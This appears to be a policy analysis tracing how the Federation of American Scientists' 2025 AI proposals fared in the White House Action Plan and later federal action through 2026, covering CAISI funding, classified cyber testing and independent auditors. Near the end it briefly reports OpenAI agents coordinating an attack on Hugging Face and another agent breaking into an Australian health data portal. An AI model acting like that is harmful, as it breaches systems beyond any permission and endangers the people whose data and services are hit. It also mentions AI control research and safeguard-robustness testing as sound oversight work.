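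Under the plan, NIST and CAISI would publish guidance to help other agencies evaluate AI for their own purposes. NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would develop the science of measuring AI, and CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. FAS had praised AISI's benchmarks and tests in general terms but had not asked for any of these measures. The plan's testbeds are also a weak match for FAS's proposals. They would let researchers try out new systems in areas such as farming and transport and bring them to market, while the only test site FAS proposed was a protected setting for examining dangerous biological abilities.

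The plan matches FAS's submission most closely on interpretability. DARPA would lead a research programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), while FAS had proposed giving the main research roles to DARPA, NIST and the NSF. The White House added robustness against attack and AI control, which means keeping a system within limits even if it misbehaves. It also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. It left out FAS's proposals for an executive order, company contributions and multi-year funding, and justified the research mainly by military and national security needs.

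### Science and government use

FAS wanted the Energy Department to lead the work on automated laboratories. Under the plan, several agencies would invest in them, and companies, agencies or research institutions could build them in collaboration with the department's national laboratories. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the plan directs the national laboratories to develop them, but the plan's wording is looser than that.

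The White House wanted the world's largest and best AI-ready scientific datasets. A government science committee would recommend minimum quality standards for biological, chemical and other data. Grant reviewers would consider the value of datasets applicants had previously released, which would give scientists a reason to publish their data. The White House would also "explore" sequencing the genomes of life on federal lands. The July plan did not include FAS's proposal to fund specific biological datasets.

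The procurement toolbox would let agencies choose among several AI models and see how other agencies use AI. FAS's platform would mainly have offered guidance, so the White House's version is more ambitious. Its catalogue of these uses draws on the AI inventories that FAS had defended, but the White House did not promise to keep the detailed 2024 instructions or to maintain the inventories for the public.

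### Threats, incidents and biology

The White House proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under Homeland Security, where operators of critical infrastructure would share information about AI security threats. Federal agencies would tell companies about known AI vulnerabilities. Officials could learn of a new capability from CAISI's tests, but the plan has nothing like the early warning system FAS proposed, which would let a developer report a capability it found before CAISI did.

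The White House also differed from FAS on AI incidents. It wanted response teams to have standards, equipment and procedures ready for AI failures, and security chiefs to consult their agencies' AI chiefs. FAS's hub would have collected reports of such failures, which could have helped the government learn how often they happen.

The White House went further than FAS in one area, biosecurity. It wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that do synthesis screening, and to enforce the rule instead of accepting institutions' word. OSTP would also help suppliers share information about suspicious customers. The White House chose CAISI to lead tests for dangerous biological capabilities instead of the two departments FAS had named, and focused the tests on the most powerful AI systems instead of specialised research tools.

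### What the White House left out, and what it reversed

The plan left out the NIST foundation and the visa, perhaps partly because both would have needed Congress. But it also left out two proposals that agencies could have at least begun without Congress. FAS had rewritten the safe harbour so that OMB and the Justice Department could act alone, and OMB could have started vetting data brokers. The White House's hackathon would invite academics to look for flaws, but the plan offered no protection to researchers who test a company's model uninvited.

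The plan included little of what the Federation proposed on privacy. The White House promised to respect privacy when building scientific datasets and proposed secure environments for restricted federal data. But it did not ask NIST to write the guide to privacy-enhancing technologies or propose a "Responsible Data Sharing Corps".

FAS and the plan both use the name "Center of Excellence", but for different things. FAS's centre would have helped state and local governments by turning NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI's risks, into practical advice. The plan's "AI Centers of Excellence" are test sites for researchers and companies. The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. FAS had not specifically asked NIST to keep those passages, so "contrary" describes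 the opposing directions of the two texts more than a direct conflict.

### No money and few dates

The Bloomberg Law opinion piece *White House's AI Action Plan Fails to Say Who Will Do the Work* (2025) called the plan "vague, contradictory, and at odds with reality in important ways". The headline is a little unfair, since the plan names at least one agency for most of its actions. But the White House attached no budget to any action, and among those that resemble FAS's proposals, only CAISI's twice-yearly meetings have a timetable.

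The plan also creates no legal duties by itself. The White House issued three executive orders alongside it, and IAPP's *AI in Every Home* notes that these do bind agencies. The orders covered "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres and exports of American AI, so none was devoted to the proposals closest to FAS's. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on national security tests but warned that the plan's value would depend on later orders and the agencies' actions.

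The White House added to CAISI's work without saying how to pay for it. Another FAS memo written after the renaming, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year in mid-2025, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. The memo proposed a "CAISI+" with secure computers and a direct line to the president in emergencies, which would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

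### Did FAS influence the plan?

The White House did not credit any commenter, as the RFI had allowed. Parts of the plan do resemble the Federation's proposals, but many other groups could say the same of theirs.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, sent its comment on 14 March (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). When the plan came out, MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* listed ARI proposals that the plan included, among them proposals on biosecurity, incident response, interpretability and national security tests. The Institute for Security and Technology also responded positively, welcoming the executive orders in its *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025).

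The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had also published its comment, *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), on 14 March. The foundation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* describes the provisions on scientific datasets and automated laboratories as "in line with my RFI recommendations", which is a claim of agreement rather than authorship.

At least one other person or group had also backed each of the four FAS proposals that most closely matched the plan. The Foundation for American Innovation's author had backed automated laboratories. Anthropic, among others, had defended AISI. ITIF's *Comments to OSTP on Development of AI Action Plan* (2025) asked OMB for standard contract terms to speed up AI purchases. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, and several co-authors asked for steady interpretability funding and a NIST working group on the subject.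 FAS's June memo on interpretability cited the working group idea.

The work of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, overlaps with FAS's, so if any of it reached the White House, it would be hard to say which organisation had delivered it. IAPS (2025) sent its own comment on 14 March, and its *Shaping America's AI Future* called for "coordinated visibility" across government, industry and research. After the plan's release, Joe O'Brien of IAPS, who had also co-written FAS's early warning memo, linked the plan's provisions on threats and incidents to the institute's earlier work on a government "nervous system" for AI threats. IAPS later posted a link to Kraprayoon's June memo on its site.

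Some of the ideas may have come from inside the government. DARPA had already run a programme on explainable AI, and the research resource and the AI inventories existed before anyone answered the RFI.

Better evidence of FAS's influence would be an email, a meeting record or an early draft that cited an FAS memo. Without one, an unusual detail that the plan shares only with FAS's work would also help. The best candidate is the grouping of DARPA, NIST and the National Science Foundation, but those are obvious agencies to choose for AI research. The plan omits FAS's more distinctive ideas, such as using FedRAMP to vet data brokers or putting safe-harbour clauses in federal contracts.

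No one involved in writing the plan is publicly known to have credited FAS, though the drafters could confirm whether they drew on its submission. Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP, told Lawfare that his job would "heavily involve leading the drafting". According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he had spent ten years at policy think tanks before writing about AI full time, so he did not need the comments to introduce him to the subject.

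Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, severely criticized the plan. But in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, he thought that some of the experts who sent comments had clearly influenced the White House, and he mentioned evaluation and interpretability. He is probably right about the comments as a whole, but we can't tell from this whose comments mattered.

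FAS does not appear to have published a statement on the plan or claimed credit for it. Its later memo *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argued that no existing federal institution had the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the Commerce Department's AI work, and proposed a new research centre to help CAISI do it.

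## What became of the shared ideas by December 2026

About a week after the Action Plan's release, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) responded with *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). FAS welcomed the provisions on interpretability, national security risks and scientific datasets. It wrote that the procurement toolbox "closely mirrors our recommendation" and that other passages "echo" Day One Project proposals, but it did not claim to have influenced them. It objected to the plan's threat to withhold AI funding from states with restrictive rules, and to the removal of bias and climate change from NIST's framework. It warned that the plan would "remain aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines".

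### A testing centre with little money

Congress's appropriations bill for the 2026 fiscal year raised NIST's funding from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion and allotted up to $55 million to its AI research and measurement, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. CAISI, which the White House had given a role in 16 actions, got much less. In May 2026, IFP estimated CAISI's operating budget at about $15 million, made up of up to $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. The fund's authority was due to expire in September 2026, and in July FAS urged Congress to renew it, in a statement listed in FAS's *Publication Archive*.

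| Budget for the centre | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | up to 10 |
| Appropriation and loan together | about 15 |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal version | 26 |
| White House request for 2027 | 27 |
| IFP's estimate for all the plan's tasks on AI readiness | at least 84 |
| "CAISI+", from the FAS memo of 2025 | 67 to 155 |

The White House requested an increase, including $16 million for faster tests of leading models, evaluations of Chinese systems and studies of AI progress. But the request would pay for little more than IFP's minimal version, which could run basic evaluations and would have to neglect many of the plan's secondary tasks.

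Some members of Congress wanted to make CAISI permanent. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write CAISI into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Anthropic had asked for such a law in its March 2025 comment. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but appropriators would still have to approve the money.

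The centre also had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. The Associated Press reported this on 8 November in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News.

The centre then stopped publishing evaluations. An earlier one, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had found "shortcomings and risks". Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, cited that work in a June letter and argued that more research of this quality would help American developers of models and benchmarks. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In the autumn, Scale AI, rather than the centre, released a related product called DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks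 of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

### CAISSI and the White House

"CAISSI" in that headline is the new name for CAISI. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

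A change in who directs CAISSI's staff matters more. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier, around the time the centre lost its director, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage it. In November, two former officials gave the Associated Press a slightly different account, saying that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

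Critics feared that political appointees might soften or bury findings that the technology industry disliked. Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages FAS's work on AI and emerging technology, told the Associated Press that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy. Others thought that being closer to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps bring it more money, which it needs.

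The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. It replied that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned his council of science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result. But the centre had stopped publishing before these reports appeared, so outsiders would have had no way to notice a change. Cairncross's office was also an unlikely source of extra capacity. Government Executive (2026) reported in June that several policy officials had left the office and that morale had fallen, partly because of misgivings about how it handled AI and cybersecurity.

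### The classified tests of Executive Order 14409

CAISI had only a small part in the most important new federal testing programme. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. The government was poorly prepared. IFP wrote that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks later.

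In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It set up a voluntary process in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) write classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberspace. NIST is one of the bodies they consult.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models".
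3. The government asks the developers of those models for access, for up to 30 days before anyone outside gets them.
4. The developer then releases the model first to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can fix their weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

The order comes closer than anything in the Action Plan to the early warning system FAS proposed in March 2025. Officials learn of a dangerous ability before the public does, and defenders get a head start. However, the order covers only cyber abilities, while FAS also wanted warnings about biological, nuclear and other threats. The process also starts with a government test, so it would miss an unexpected discovery that a company makes on its own and never submits.

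The secrecy drew criticism at once. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* contrasted the process with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies publish at least some of their criteria or keep records that courts and experts can later review. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom of information law and then sued, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, a disclosure that Marcus (2026) described as very partial in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

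### FAS asks for outside assessors

On 9 October FAS published a memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which accepts voluntary participation, classified tests and a final decision by the NSA. FAS did not ask the administration to abandon the order. Liu objected that the NSA helps write the tests and then decides alone who has passed them. If it wrongly designates a harmless model, the developer loses time unnecessarily, and if it misses a dangerous one, the model is released without the intended safeguards. Companies may also decline to take part because they can't see the tests or check that rivals face the same ones.

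Liu wanted the Defense Department to give the testing to federally funded research and development centres. These laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work under long-term agreements with a sponsoring agency and are usually run by universities or nonprofits. A centre would test each model on isolated computers, for instance by checking whether it can break into software and whether its safeguards withstand repeated attempts to get round them. For each standard, the centre would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the decision, but would have the centre's written technical record to work from.

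Liu estimated the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations a year at the start. Even $20 million is twice what Congress gave CAISI.

The second recommendation was cheaper. NIST would spend about $2.5 million to write public criteria for trusted partners, after inviting comments. A company would have to show that it served critical infrastructure, could keep the model secure, would log its use, and would produce a public benefit in proportion to its commercial advantage. Liu pointed to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA partnership founded in 2021, which never published clear membership rules. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's own advisers later told it to explain how others could join.

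In March 2025, FAS wanted AISI to be a pillar of AI policy. Liu later gave two reasons for not assigning these tests to AISI's successor: it probably lacked the staff to finish enough of them in 30 days, and it was not one of the national security bodies to which the order had given authority.

The proposed assessors are more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would sponsor them. Liu conceded that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but thought them clearly better than a single agency checking its own work. That seems right, though the public could not verify it because the results would remain classified.

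### Who should choose the auditors?

On 28 September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a broader system for private testing in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas P. Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. They observed that an AI company today either tests its own models or picks the firm that does, whereas carmakers and drug companies cannot simply certify themselves.

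Their clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them on the government's behalf. Companies that opted in would pay fees into a common system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors would have less reason to please a company because it could not reward a lenient report with another contract.

This fills a gap in the 2025 submission, which did not work out who would pay private evaluators or vouch for them. Garcia and Siegel Singh also thought that federal agencies had become a weaker foundation because recent Supreme Court decisions had reduced their independence and the weight given to their expertise. They therefore wanted Congress to secure a role for agencies in overseeing private auditors. A familiar weakness of the fee system is that a company that expects a bad audit can decline to join.

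The day after the memo appeared, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. As of early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. So the White House has accepted that outsiders should examine AI companies, but the companies will hire them, which is the arrangement Garcia and Siegel Singh had criticised.

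By December 2026, many others had taken up AI evaluation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveyed schemes from state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, described three major proposals in Congress that would each set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three, none of which is law, would let the government block dangerous models, a power that FAS did not request in 2025.

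The submission by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) relied on voluntary schemes almost everywhere, but FAS later became critical of them. In a September 2026 post on "soft law", meaning commitments that nobody can enforce, it warned of "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

### Interpretability and scientific data

Interpretability was the closest match between the submission and the plan, but it is unclear whether DARPA ever launched the research programme that the White House described, or how much money it received. CAISI probably could not afford its share of the work. IFP estimated that a centre with $26 million a year would lack the capacity to collaborate with DARPA or hold the planned hackathon, while one with $84 million could spare a small team for both. CAISI had little more than half of the lower amount.

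Scientific data received far more attention from the White House. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which put the Energy Department in charge of a platform for training AI on federal scientific data. In December the department issued a request for information on preparing its data for AI models. On 22 July 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported a much larger commitment. But Kratsios told lawmakers the same day that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

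Someone has to make the measurements behind AI-ready data, so cuts to ordinary research could undo part of the benefit. The $5 billion can substitute for the submission's life-science proposal only if some of it pays for new data. FAS also reported in January 2026 that the Energy Department had lost organisational capacity and cancelled awards for what FAS called political reasons. Those reports concerned clean energy, but the same department was supposed to lead several of the AI projects FAS had proposed.

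### Biosecurity

The Action Plan had promised to enforce synthesis screening through federal research funding. Eleven months later, Sam Weiss Evans wrote in *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), that "even limited screening measures are only just gathering steam in Congress". A July memo in FAS's archive added that officials still lacked the means to enforce existing synthesis safeguards as synthesis became technically easier.

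Evans blamed the structure of government more than the people in it. After each scare, officials hand the new problem to whichever agency is convenient, so dozens of agencies now share responsibility and none has the main job of preventing biological threats. Each agency also tends to look for dangers its existing tools can find. A congressional commission on biotechnology had unanimously reached a similar conclusion in 2025. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, a bill before Congress, would require the White House to identify gaps in the system and plan how to consolidate it.

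Evans set out seven requirements for a new agency. He imagined that it would have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades and, within two years, a trial system for suppliers to report suspicious orders without fear of blame. Those figures cannot be tested, and merging agencies can itself take years.

Evans's diagnosis also counts against FAS's own proposal from March 2025, which he would call a piecemeal fix. FAS had asked two existing departments to start another joint programme, this time to test biological AI tools.

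### Staff, and the ideas the plan left out

The government struggles to hire AI specialists partly because of pay. In its memo on a National AI Laboratory, the Federation of American Scientists found that nearly two fifths of the plan's recommendations involved the Commerce Department, where pay is capped, as it is in most of the government. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap, and senior researchers five times as much or more. FAS therefore proposed a research centre outside the civil service. A small prototype would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, but similar centres have taken about 18 months to set up. In July 2026 FAS also suggested that New Jersey and Virginia place groups of early-career technologists in key offices. This idea is similar to, but more modest than, the federal centre for state and local governments that it had proposed in 2025.

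In its memo on the laboratory, FAS also lowered its expectations for the NIST foundation, writing that the foundation could not supply lasting technical capacity on a large scale. Members of Congress first introduced the EPIC Act, which would create the foundation, before the 2025 submission and have since reintroduced it. IFP still supported the bill in May 2026 but described its passage as uncertain.

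The case for incident reporting had grown stronger by December 2026, but there was still no national hub of the kind FAS had designed. The FAS article *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) described two incidents from that summer. In one, hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the other, an OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public health system. The article linked to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and to a BBC report. Because the press covers incidents this dramatic anyway, the hub would have been more useful for the smaller failures that came before them.

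The safe harbour that FAS wanted for uninvited researchers has no obvious successor. The Accord's auditors and the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would gain access to a company by agreement or by law.
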